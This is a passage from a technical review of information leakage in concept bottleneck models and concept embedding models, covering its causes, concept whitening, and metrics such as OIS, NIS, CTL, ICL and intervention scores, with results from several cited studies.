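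|---|---|---|---|
| Three concepts, three scores | above 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Two concepts, two scores | 0.97–0.98 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Two concepts, two scores and a spare unit | above 0.999 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.68–0.69 |

Without leakage, every AUC in the last two columns would be 0.5. Removing the third concept from training raised the scores' AUC for predicting that concept from about 0.65 to about 0.75. The scores also became slightly worse at predicting their own concepts. An AUC of 0.75 is enough for near-perfect task performance because the label predictor can combine both scores and needs the third coordinate only when the first two have different signs.

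Mahinpei and colleagues added the spare unit as a side channel to see whether it would pick up the missing third concept. It did not do so reliably, with an AUC for that concept of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. This average is hard to interpret because an AUC near 0 means that the unit tracks the concept in reverse, which is just as informative as an AUC near 1. The wide spread suggests that the unit did track the concept in some runs. The two supervised scores still predicted the missing concept with an AUC of nearly 0.7, so the spare unit reduced the leakage into them but did not end it.

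Parisini and colleagues repeated the comparison on all five of their datasets. They first trained label predictors on the true concept labels, to find out how much accuracy the missing concepts cost:

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Accuracy from all true labels | Accuracy from the remaining true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 1 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 2 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
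| 3dshapes | 2 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
| CUB | 90 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| HAM10K | 8 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

TabularToy is a version of the three-coordinate task in which the coordinates have a correlation of 0.25. Two labels are therefore slightly more useful than in the original, which is why the accuracy is 78.6% instead of 75%.

They then trained joint models with soft scores at low, intermediate and high λ, with and without the removed concepts. The incomplete set produced more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. At low λ, models with incomplete sets were about as accurate on the task as models with complete ones, because leaked information made up for the missing concepts. At high λ, the task accuracy of the models with incomplete sets fell.

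Espinosa Zarlenga found a similar pattern on CUB, where reducing the number of concepts lowered accuracy more in models that limit task leakage, such as independently trained ones, than in the others.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a side channel on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts. The more task information a set lacked, the more often interventions to correct concepts made predictions worse. The researchers measured this harm, not leakage, so their result supports the link between incomplete sets and leakage only indirectly.

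### A label predictor too simple for the task

Even a complete concept set can leave the label predictor unable to compute the answer. A linear label predictor, for example, fails at some tasks that depend on combinations of concepts. Suppose, as an illustration, that the task label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor that receives the true labels can get at most three of the four combinations right. The encoder can solve the problem for it by changing the scores:

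| Concepts present | Score for concept 1 | Score for concept 2 | Sum of scores | Task label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Only concept 1 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.44 | 1 |
| Only concept 2 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 1 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A linear predictor with a threshold of 1.25 on the sum of the scores now gets every case right. Each score also shows whether the other concept is present, so either score alone determines the task label. If the four combinations of concepts are equally common, neither concept label alone contains any information about the task, so all the task information in each individual score is leakage.

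Parisini and colleagues tested this cause by adding products of concepts to the task formulas of their three synthetic datasets while keeping the label predictor linear. Given the true concept labels, a linear predictor reached 68.7% on TabularToy, 80.7% on dSprites and 85.9% on 3dshapes, compared with 100% on the original tasks. Jointly trained models leaked more on the modified tasks in seven of nine comparisons (three datasets at three levels of λ). A high λ generally did not make up for the unsuitable label predictor.

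This evidence is weaker than the evidence on missing concepts. According to the printed formula, the modified TabularToy label is true when the third concept and at least one of the other two are present. A linear predictor can compute that exactly by giving the third concept a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, and requiring a total of at least 3. So either the printed formula is wrong or the 68.7% has another cause, such as poor training. Parisini and colleagues also could not run the test on CUB or HAM10K, because a linear predictor is already almost perfect there. All nine comparisons therefore use synthetic data, and a linear label predictor would not be a reason for leakage on those two real datasets.

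An incomplete concept set and an overly simple label predictor both lower task accuracy and raise leakage. To tell them apart, Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concept labels, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible predictor does much better, the linear one was too simple. If accuracy stays low no matter how flexible the predictor is, the concepts are probably incomplete.

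### Why leakage levels off above zero

Raising λ, the weight on the concept loss, weakens the task's influence on the encoder, but soft scores still reflect how far an input is from the concept boundary. At very high λ, joint training approaches sequential training, whose scores also leak, so leakage should level off at about the sequential model's level instead of falling to zero. That level depends on the data, the encoder and the type of score.

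In practice, λ can also be too high. Parisini and colleagues found that as λ increased, leakage fell to its minimum and stayed roughly constant over a range of values, but training often began to fail beyond that range, typically when λ was about 10 or more. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs reached a task accuracy above 90% at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in the models with soft scores rose again to well above its minimum. They attribute both problems to strong concept supervision that makes the model learn the task poorly. That explains the loss of accuracy better than the renewed leakage, which would not be expected from either the task's pull on the scores or the distance effect.

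## Concepts represented by vectors

An ordinary CBM gives its label predictor one number per concept. Other models give it a vector for each concept. A vector of 16 numbers can record an input's position along 16 directions instead of one. Training still compares only one number per concept with the concept label, so it leaves most of the vector's content unsupervised.

### The concept embedding model

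The standard example is the concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022). It processes an image in five steps:

1. A neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, h.
2. For each concept i, two single-layer networks turn h into a positive vector, c⁺ᵢ, which stands for "concept present", and a negative vector, c⁻ᵢ, which stands for "concept absent". Each has m numbers.
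3. A scoring function takes a weighted sum of the 2m numbers in both vectors and applies a sigmoid. The result is the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. All concepts share the same weights.
4. The model mixes the two vectors by this probability: ĉᵢ = pᵢc⁺ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)c⁻ᵢ.
5. The label predictor, usually a single linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

On CUB, m is 16, so the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers for the 112 concepts. Training is joint, with the concept loss applied only to the probabilities.

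Suppose the model gives "has black wings" a probability of 0.1, so the mixture is 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻. If a person sees black wings and sets the probability to 1, the label predictor receives only c⁺. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) point out in *V-CEM* that c⁺ still depends on the image. But in an ordinary CBM, a correction replaces everything the encoder put into that concept's score.

The model's training also includes random interventions, called RandInt, which are meant to prepare it for corrections. For each concept independently, RandInt replaces the predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time. The task loss then adjusts only the vector that matches the true label. In an ordinary CBM, the same procedure instead replaces the whole score. This helped slightly on CUB but did harm on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces used with a deliberately incomplete concept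 set.

### Why the vectors can carry other information

The concept loss depends on the vectors only through the probability. When m is 16, the scoring function reduces 32 numbers to one weighted sum, so those numbers can change in 31 independent directions without affecting the concept loss. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, encoding the animal in the scores for fur and tail raised an ordinary CBM's concept loss by about 0.0005 nats, but a CEM can encode it without raising the loss.

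Suppose each vector has two numbers and the scoring function uses only the first. The positive vector for "fur" could be (1, 1) for cats and (1, −1) for dogs. Both animals get the same probability of having fur, but the second number identifies the animal. Rounding the probability to 1 would not remove this signal, because it is in the vector, not the probability.

The vectors in the designers' CUB model can hold much more information than this. The model's h also has 16 numbers, and each positive vector is computed from h by one linear layer and an invertible activation function. Unless the layer's weights are degenerate, h can be reconstructed from one concept's positive vector, and h contains everything the network has kept about the photograph. The vector for wing colour can therefore contain as much information about the beak as the vector for beak shape does.

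### What trained vectors contain

Parisini and colleagues examined CEMs with 16-number vectors on the five datasets they had used for ordinary CBMs. They estimated the fraction of the uncertainty about the task label that each mixed vector removes, I(ĉᵢ;Y)/H(Y), and averaged it over the concepts. Unlike the leakage scores for single numbers, this measure does not subtract the information in the true concept label, because the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions. It is useful for comparing CEMs but does not give the exact amount of leakage.

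In a two-dimensional plot of the first concept's vectors, the points clustered by task label. On TabularToy, finer groupings within these clusters matched the values of the other concepts. The CEM's designers had seen a similar pattern on CUB. Their vectors for "has white wings" formed separate clusters for birds with and without white wings, and within each cluster, birds of the same species lay close together. They presented this as a meaningful hierarchy. It is also task leakage, because the vectors distinguish between white-winged species that have the same label for this concept.

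Across the models, task accuracy rose with the amount of task information in the vectors, while concept accuracy was related to neither. Some link between task accuracy and task information is unavoidable, because the label predictor receives only the vectors. The lack of a link with concept accuracy is stronger evidence of leakage, because a model that relied mainly on its concepts should do worse on the task when it gets more of them wrong.

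In CEMs, a higher λ or more frequent random interventions made each vector more informative about its own concept, as intended, but also about the other concepts. In ordinary CBMs, by contrast, interconcept leakage falls as λ rises. Leakage in the CEMs' probabilities did fall, and Parisini and colleagues conclude that the leaked information in effect moves from the probabilities into the vectors. They found no combination of λ and intervention frequency that improved concept learning while reducing interconcept leakage.

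When concepts are correlated, some of this increase may be legitimate, because a vector that represents its own concept better also becomes more informative about related ones. But correlation can't explain the increase in the versions of dSprites and 3dshapes tested, where the concepts are uncorrelated. A more likely cause is that all the vectors come from the same h, which has to represent every concept more clearly as concept supervision increases.

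An earlier experiment also suggests that CEMs depend little on their named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the CUB concepts, and a CEM's accuracy barely changed when they removed up to 90% of them. With 28 of the 112 concepts, it identified 76.8% of the birds, compared with 77.1% with the full set. The true labels of a few attributes are enough to identify most birds in CUB, as the earlier test with 22 concepts showed, so stable accuracy is not conclusive by itself. But ordinary CBMs trained on the same subsets lost more accuracy than CEMs, which suggests that the vectors supplied information the concept scores lacked.

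The designers also found that a linear classifier could predict the 84 concepts left out of training from the 28 vectors, with an average accuracy of 94.3%. They took this as a sign that the representations are interpretable. It is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from leakage, since CUB's species-level labels make many attributes predictable from one another.

Leakage scores for single concept predictions were also higher for a CEM than for an ordinary CBM. In *Measuring What Matters*, which used one training run per model, the CEM scored 0.098 for task leakage, compared with 0.052 for the CBM, and 0.024 for interconcept leakage, compared with 0.012.

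### Alignment leakage

A CEM produces a positive and a negative vector for each concept on every input. Parisini and colleagues call the vector that matches the concept's true label "aligned", so the positive vector is aligned when the concept is present and the negative vector when it is absent. A correct intervention selects the aligned vector. Alignment leakage occurs when aligned vectors carry more information about the task label than unaligned ones.

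For example, a crow's positive vector for "has black wings" might contain strong hints about the species, while its negative vector contains almost none. A person who corrects the concept to "present" would then also give the label predictor those hints. The prediction could improve for reasons that have little to do with wing colour, so better predictions after corrections do not show that a CEM is free of leakage.

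Parisini and colleagues measured the effect by subtracting the task information in unaligned vectors from that in aligned ones, separately for positive and negative vectors, and adding the two differences. The sum was clearly above zero on TabularToy and CUB but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K. Where the effect appeared, it was stronger at high λ and with frequent random interventions.

The mixing formula may explain the effect, because the task loss adjusts the positive vector in proportion to p and the negative vector in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.98 for a crow's black wings, the positive vector receives 49 times as much weight as the negative one. A high λ pushes p towards the true label, and a random intervention sets p to exactly that label, so both concentrate the task loss's adjustments on the vector that matches the label. This does not explain why the effect was absent from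 three of the datasets.

### Concept whitening

If leakage mixes concepts together, one possible remedy is to force their representations apart. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) had already proposed a method that does something like this, although its aim was to make a network's inner layers easier to understand. In an image network, each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the filter responds. Concept whitening assigns one such map to each concept.

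Concept whitening aligns the axes of a layer's output space with chosen concepts in two steps. The first step, whitening, subtracts the mean from the layer's outputs and multiplies them by a matrix W, chosen so that every output has a variance of 1 and no two outputs are correlated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the original outputs, this requires WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Any rotation preserves these properties, so the second step searches for the rotation that gives example images of each concept the highest possible values on that concept's axis. Training alternates between the main task and this alignment.

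With whitening, four standard networks stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Cosine similarity is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors in the same direction. Between images of different concepts, it averaged about 0.05 with whitening and 0.74 without. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that complete decorrelation might be too strict, since concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" occur together.

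Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons why whitening doesn't stop leakage. First, uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. Suppose A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and B is A². Their correlation is zero, but A determines B. Whitening removes only linear relationships, and a neural network can also use nonlinear ones.

The usual test of purity reduces each feature map to one number and checks whether that number predicts the right concept. But a map with a bright patch on the left can have the same average as one with a bright patch on the right, and later layers that receive the whole map can still distinguish them.

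Mahinpei and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether handwritten digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4. They aligned two of its eight feature maps with "is 1" and "is 2", but aligned none with "is 3". Most training runs achieved a high purity score for only one of the two aligned concepts, so they analysed a run that passed all three of the original purity checks. Given any one of the eight maps, a separate network could still predict each of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy. This is far more than a pure map would allow, even though always answering "no" would score about 83% because each digit makes up roughly a sixth of the data.

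It is less certain that their own label predictor could use this information. It received only the average of each map after a pooling step, which is close to the single number the purity score uses. The objection is stronger when whitening comes earlier in a network and later layers process the full maps. Even so, the weights in this run were misleading. The label predictor gave the map for "is 1" a weight of 0.874 and the map for "is 2" a weight of 0.056, although both concepts matter equally to the task.

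### Extra capacity by design

The designers of the CEM do not regard its extra capacity as an oversight. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave each concept a vector so that the model could stay accurate when the concepts are incomplete or the label predictor is simple. They measured how much information the bottleneck held about the input and found that it kept growing during training, whereas in ordinary CBMs the scores tended to lose such information. They described this as overcoming the information bottleneck. The gains in task accuracy were large on some datasets:

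| Dataset | Ordinary CBM with soft scores | CEM | Network without concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Dot | 48.2% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| CUB | 73.0% | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 25.1% | 30.6% | 26.8% |

XOR follows the "exactly one of two concepts" rule used earlier to illustrate a label predictor too simple for its task. An ordinary encoder could in principle distort its scores to compensate for the predictor's simplicity, but it did not in this experiment.

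The Dot dataset shows directly that a CEM's accuracy can depend on leakage. Each example contains two random arrows in a plane, and the task is to predict whether the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The two concepts record only which side of a fixed line each arrow points to. Two arrows on the same side are within 90 degrees of each other three-quarters of the time, and two on opposite sides only a quarter of the time, so the true concept labels allow an accuracy of at most 75%. The CEM scores 22 points above that limit, and this extra accuracy must come from information that the labels do not contain.

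One compromise keeps the vectors but limits how freely they vary. De Santis and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each vector towards one of two learned, fixed vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". In their formulation, moving the centre of a vector's distribution a distance d from the fixed vector adds d²/2 nats to the penalty before weighting, so the model is penalised for encoding extra information. With a weight of zero the model behaves like a CEM, and increasing the weight brings it closer to an ordinary CBM.

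De Santis and colleagues chose a weight of 0.05, at which their model reached 64.5% on a different CelebA task. A CEM matched this, while an ordinary CBM with a two-layer label predictor reached 51.0%. They did not measure leakage directly, but the 13.5-point advantage over the ordinary CBM suggests that their vectors still carried considerable information beyond the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga has since defended this kind of leakage as necessary when concepts are incomplete. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that task leakage can make a model more expressive but argues that interconcept leakage is always undesirable. By that standard, the CEM's task leakage may be acceptable for the accuracy it adds, but the interconcept leakage that grows with concept supervision is a defect.

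## How leakage is detected and measured

The accuracy figures researchers usually report for concept bottleneck models (CBMs) do not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs with soft scores on 3dshapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both reached concept and task accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 remained perfect, while the model with λ = 0.01 classified only about a third of the images correctly.

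They summarise such losses in an intervention score:

S_int = A_ref − A_true

Here A_true is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives the true concept labels, and A_ref is the accuracy of a label predictor of the same design trained on those labels. Their difference excludes errors that any predictor of that design would make. The intervention score was 0.000 for the model with λ = 0.1 and 0.674 for the one with λ = 0.01. Two models trained on TabularToy, with concept accuracies of 0.993 and 0.995, had intervention scores of 0.000 and 0.301.

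The AUC, which unlike concept accuracy does not depend on a cut-off, was also 1.000 for both 3dshapes models. An AUC of 1.000 means that every image with the concept scores higher than every image without it, regardless of the order within each group. That order can carry leaked information.

### Predicting what a score should not contain

The least demanding test needs only a trained encoder and task labels. One classifier learns the task from the soft scores and another from the same scores rounded to 0 or 1. The gap in accuracy indicates how much the unrounded values add. Mahinpei and colleagues also recommend using the gap to check the concepts. If soft scores predict the task much better than rounded ones, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, or an expert may need to split them into more useful ones.

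A small gap does not rule out leakage, since the classifier may be too simple to use the leaked information, or the rounded scores may already determine the task. The gap also reflects all the concepts together, so it cannot show which scores leak.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested single scores by trying to predict each concept from the score of another. The concepts in their three-coordinate task were independent, so any AUC above 0.5 indicated leakage. Most real concepts, however, are correlated. If black wings and black tails tend to occur together, even the true label for wings helps predict the tail, so a fair test has to allow for this correlation.

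Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, built this allowance into the oracle impurity score (OIS). For each pair of concepts i and j, a small neural network learns to predict the true label of j from the score of i. Its AUC on test data becomes the entry π(ĉ,c)_ij of a matrix. A second matrix, π(c,c), repeats the exercise with the true label of i in place of its score. With k concepts, the OIS is the scaled distance between the two matrices:

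OIS = (2/k) √( Σ_ij [π(ĉ,c)_ij − π(c,c)_ij]² )

A value of 0 means the scores predict every concept exactly as well as the labels do, and 1 is the maximum. For example, three independent concepts might have scores that each predict their own concept perfectly and the other two with an AUC of 0.65, roughly what Mahinpei and colleagues found for a complete set. Six of the nine entries then differ by 0.15, so the OIS is (2/3) × √(6 × 0.15²) = 0.24.

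Because the OIS squares the differences, it also rises when a score predicts other concepts worse than the labels do, and chance errors cannot cancel out. If every entry is off by 0.03 in either direction, the OIS is 0.06 even without leakage. This may be why Parisini and colleagues, who regard hard CBMs as free of leakage by definition, found an OIS above zero for them on every dataset they tried, at levels comparable to those of models that leaked substantially.

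The OIS also varies widely across repeated evaluations of the same model, because each evaluation trains new networks. For the 112 CUB concepts, one evaluation requires 12,432 networks for the pairs of different concepts alone. The OIS does not measure task leakage, because it never uses the task label.

Information about a concept can also be spread over several scores that each reveal little alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score (NIS) for this case. A concept's niche contains the scores whose absolute correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold. A classifier tries to predict the concept from the scores outside the niche, and the NIS averages the resulting AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means the scores outside the niches are uninformative.

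The NIS does not subtract what the true labels would predict, so correlated concepts can raise it even if nothing leaks. At high thresholds, a concept's own score can fall outside its niche, which raises the NIS further. Parisini and colleagues found high values for hard CBMs on every dataset. When they compared pairs of models, the leakier model tended to have the lower NIS, although it should have the higher one.

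The oracle impurity score (OIS) and niche impurity score (NIS) are still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). Neither shows whether an encoder uses the right part of the image, a property called locality. Raman and colleagues found that the scores could not distinguish models with locality from models without it, because both scores compare a model's outputs with labels on unaltered images.

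### Intervention curves

An intervention curve plots task accuracy against the number of predicted concepts replaced with their true values. Plotting it requires concept labels for the test data but no extra training. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this kind of check an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly.

In a model with one number per concept, replacing every score with its true value removes any other information the scores carried. If accuracy then falls, the label predictor was probably relying on information that the concept labels do not contain. Parisini and colleagues go further and treat a fall as conclusive proof of leakage in such models.

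A label predictor can also fail on true concept values without any leakage, because it has adapted to scores on a different scale. For example, suppose a model always scores a concept 0.95 when it is present and 0.45 when it is absent. These scores carry exactly the information in the concept labels. If the task label is 1 when at least two of three concepts are present, a linear predictor can add up the scores and use a threshold of 2.1. One present concept gives a sum of 1.85 and two give 2.35, so every prediction is correct. When true values replace the scores, two present concepts add up to only 2, so the predictor gets those cases wrong. Such scores are unlikely in a well-trained model, since the concept loss pushes them towards 0 and 1.

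A rise in accuracy after the concepts are corrected does not rule out leakage, because the correction also removes the encoder's mistakes. Suppose these mistakes lower a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points and leaked information raises it by 4. Correcting every concept removes both effects, so accuracy rises by 6 points.

The intervention test is even less informative for CEMs, because the vector selected by a correction still carries leaked information. Parisini and colleagues found intervention scores near zero in CEMs with severe task leakage. Even for ordinary CBMs, an intervention curve cannot distinguish task leakage from interconcept leakage.

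*Measuring What Matters* uses a control that separates leaked information from repaired mistakes. Its benchmark consists of computer-generated pictures of two types of robot, distinguished by their body parts. The researchers intervened on each model by rounding its own scores for the selected concepts to "present" if they were above 0.5 and "absent" otherwise. This repairs no mistakes, so a loss of accuracy points to information that the rounding removed.

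They compared ordinary CBMs trained on correct concept labels with label-free CBMs, which use CLIP to label the concepts automatically. The results below are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received an intervention:

| Concepts | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Those that determine the robot's type | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Those a person would list from the training pictures | 0.0 | +27.7 |
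| The same list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model, labelled by CLIP | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The label-free models lost about as much accuracy when their scores were replaced with their own answers as when they were replaced with the true values. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding the original scores rather than from the content of the corrections. Some of it may still come from a change of scale, because an intervention on these models sets a score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values.

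Without this control, the cause of a fall in accuracy can be unclear. On 25 species from CUB, correcting every concept of a label-free CBM cut its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% in a single run. Leakage could explain this, but CLIP and the human annotators could also disagree about what some attributes look like, so that the true values mean something different from the scores they replace.

### Measuring leakage in bits

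Mutual information allows researchers to measure an amount of leakage directly. Let Ĉ stand for all the concept scores together. Conditional leakage is the information they add about the task for someone who already knows every concept label:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage this way, as do Makonnen and colleagues.

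Parisini and colleagues instead examine the concepts one at a time. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y)] / H(Y))

It measures how much more a score reveals about the task than the concept label does, as a fraction of the total uncertainty about the task. If the score reveals less than the label, the result is set to zero. Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares concept i with a different concept j:

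ICL_ij = max(0, I(Ĉ_i;Ĉ_j)/√(H(Ĉ_i)H(Ĉ_j)) − I(C_i;C_j)/√(H(C_i)H(C_j)))

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs.

The earlier illustration with four equally common species shows how the measures differ. There the wing score carries 2 bits about the species and the wing label carries 1, so CTL for wings is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Let the score for "has a red belly" always equal its label. The wing score also determines the belly score, and they share 1 bit. Their entropies are 2 bits and 1 bit, and the two labels are independent, so ICL is 1/√(2 × 1) − 0 = 0.71. The table adds two variations:

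| Model | Conditional leakage | CTL for wings | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing score identifies the species; wings are the only concept | 1 bit | 0.5 | not defined |
| Wing score identifies the species; wings and belly are both concepts | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Wing score records belly colour instead; both are concepts | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |

With both concepts, conditional leakage is zero because the two labels already identify the species. The wing score still contains information beyond wing colour, so a person who reads it as describing only the wings would be misled. Conditional leakage is therefore of little use when a concept set is complete.

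In the last row, CTL is zero because it compares amounts of information, not content. Belly colour is as informative about the species as wing colour, so the swap leaves the total unchanged. ICL detects the swap, and concept accuracy would too, since the wing score would be wrong half the time.

CTL and ICL can also miss information that only a combination of scores reveals. For example, an encoder for pictures of cats and dogs might raise the "fur" score slightly for pictures taken indoors, and the "tail" score slightly for indoor cats and outdoor dogs. If the four combinations of animal and setting are equally common, the two shifts are independent of each other and neither alone reveals the animal, but together they always identify it. Conditional leakage would include this bit of information, which CTL and ICL would miss.

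Definitions of interconcept leakage also vary. Espinosa Zarlenga's position paper describes it as one concept's score containing more information about another concept than the first concept's true label does, or I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j). The formula printed there has i in place of j, which cannot hold because I(C_i;C_i) is the entropy of C_i, the most information any score can provide about that concept. ICL instead compares two concepts' scores, so it also counts shared information that concerns neither concept, such as the background of a photograph.

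*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the name ICL for a slightly different formula, which divides both mutual informations by the entropies of the scores. Values from papers that use different versions are therefore not comparable. For example, if two scores each have 2 bits of entropy and share 1 bit, while their labels each have 1 bit of entropy and share 0.5 bits, the original ICL is 1/2 − 0.5/1 = 0, but this version gives (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

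ICL is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 for discrete variables, but not for continuous scores. The standard extension of entropy to continuous variables depends on the units and can be negative, so the size of ICL depends partly on how the software estimates the entropies. CTL avoids this problem in classification because it divides only by the entropy of the discrete task label.

### Do the scores agree with interventions?

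Parisini and colleagues checked CTL, ICL and the OIS against the intervention score on eight datasets. These included two versions of each synthetic dataset, one with weakly correlated or uncorrelated concepts and one with strongly correlated concepts. For each dataset, they trained at least 60 models with soft scores or logits and a wide range of λ, then calculated how closely each leakage measure tracked the loss of accuracy under intervention. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship:

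| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
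| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL correlated more strongly with the intervention score than the OIS did on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level on each. ICL's correlation was significant on five datasets and the OIS's on three. ICL was slightly behind the OIS on three of the eight datasets, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores systematically outperform it. The new scores' advantage was clearest on the two real datasets. On HAM10K, the OIS had essentially no relationship with the intervention score.

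CTL and ICL, unlike the OIS, also stayed close to zero for hard CBMs, whether or not the concepts were correlated. This is good evidence that both measures respond to leakage and not just to ordinary relationships between concepts.

Even so, CTL accounted for only 24% to 71% of the variation in the intervention score, depending on the dataset. Some of the mismatch may come from the benchmark, because interventions can miss leakage. The choice of models may also have inflated the agreement, because they differed mainly in λ, which affects both leakage and the response to interventions. A harder test would be to predict which of several models trained with the same λ will respond badly to corrections.

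The scores can also be calculated for individual concepts. Parisini and colleagues examined a pair of dSprites models and found that one concept leaked about equally in both, while others leaked much more in one model than in the other. An average across concepts hides these differences, which matter when deciding which concepts are safe to correct.

Other researchers have begun to use the leakage scores CTL and ICL as a routine check. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains sets of similarly accurate models with a penalty that makes their concept scores differ. Extra leakage could produce such differences, but on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, neither CTL nor ICL was higher with the penalty.

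### Estimating mutual information

All three information measures depend on probabilities that researchers must estimate from a limited number of examples. Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which avoids fitting a model. For each example, it measures the distance to the third-nearest neighbour using both variables together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable separately. If the variables are closely related, examples that are close on one tend to be close on both, so these counts are small.

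The method works well for pairs of single numbers. With more dimensions, neighbours are farther apart, which contributes to bias in the estimates. Parisini and colleagues did not apply CTL and ICL to the vectors in CEMs because of this bias. Subtracting an estimate for a one-number label from an estimate for a 16-number vector could show leakage where there is none, or hide leakage that exists.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate conditional leakage with two classifiers. One predicts the task label from the concept labels, and the other predicts it from both the concept labels and the scores. Each classifier's loss, the average of −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer, estimates the uncertainty about the task label that remains given its inputs. The difference between the two losses estimates the leakage.

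An imperfect classifier overstates uncertainty. Suppose the true uncertainty is 1.00 bit without the scores and 0.50 bits with them, so the leakage is 0.50 bits. If the classifiers' losses are 1.05 and 0.70 bits, the estimated leakage is only 0.35 bits. Underestimation seems more likely because the second classifier has more inputs and is harder to fit, but a poor first classifier raises the estimate. The estimate can even be negative, although true conditional leakage cannot. Overconfident classifiers also distort the losses, so Makonnen and colleagues rescale the predicted probabilities before calculating the losses.

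To test the method, the researchers generated data in which they could control the amount of leakage. Some input features determined the concepts, while others influenced the task label and the concept scores without determining the concepts. The researchers constructed the scores directly instead of training an encoder. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage. They tried 30 divisions of the features with 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts, two levels of noise, and datasets of 500, 2,000 or 10,000 examples.

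The estimates generally fell as expected, but their quality depended on the number of features and concepts. They followed the expected trend more closely with 2,500 features than with 500. They were usually higher, and fell less consistently, with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a small bottleneck may leave more room for leakage and make entropy harder to estimate. When two models have different numbers of concepts, it is therefore difficult to tell how much of the difference between their estimates is due to leakage and how much is due to the estimator.

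The choice of classifier mattered as well:

| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, which adds decision trees that correct earlier errors | Clearest and most stable downward trend; rarely negative |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | Good with little noise; less stable and sometimes negative with more |
| Random forest, which averages many separate decision trees | Small values that barely changed with leakage; often negative |

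A researcher who used only a random forest could conclude that a leaky model hardly leaks. XGBoost is a better default, but the experiments support its use mainly for comparisons. Its estimates usually move in the right direction, but Makonnen and colleagues did not compare them with a known true value, so the number of bits may be wrong.

A preliminary test with trained encoders also gave plausible results. In jointly trained CBMs with soft scores, estimated leakage fell as λ rose, as Parisini and colleagues found for CTL and ICL. Makonnen and colleagues propose dividing conditional leakage by I(Y;X|C), all the task information that the input contains beyond the concept labels. The ratio would measure the share of this information that leaks through the scores, but it requires a third classifier, which adds another source of error.

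### Finding the decisions that depend on leakage

A single number for a whole model does not show which predictions rely on leaked information. Ragkousis and Parbhoo address this by using decision trees as label predictors. A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests, each on one concept, until the example reaches an endpoint called a leaf.

Their method has three steps:

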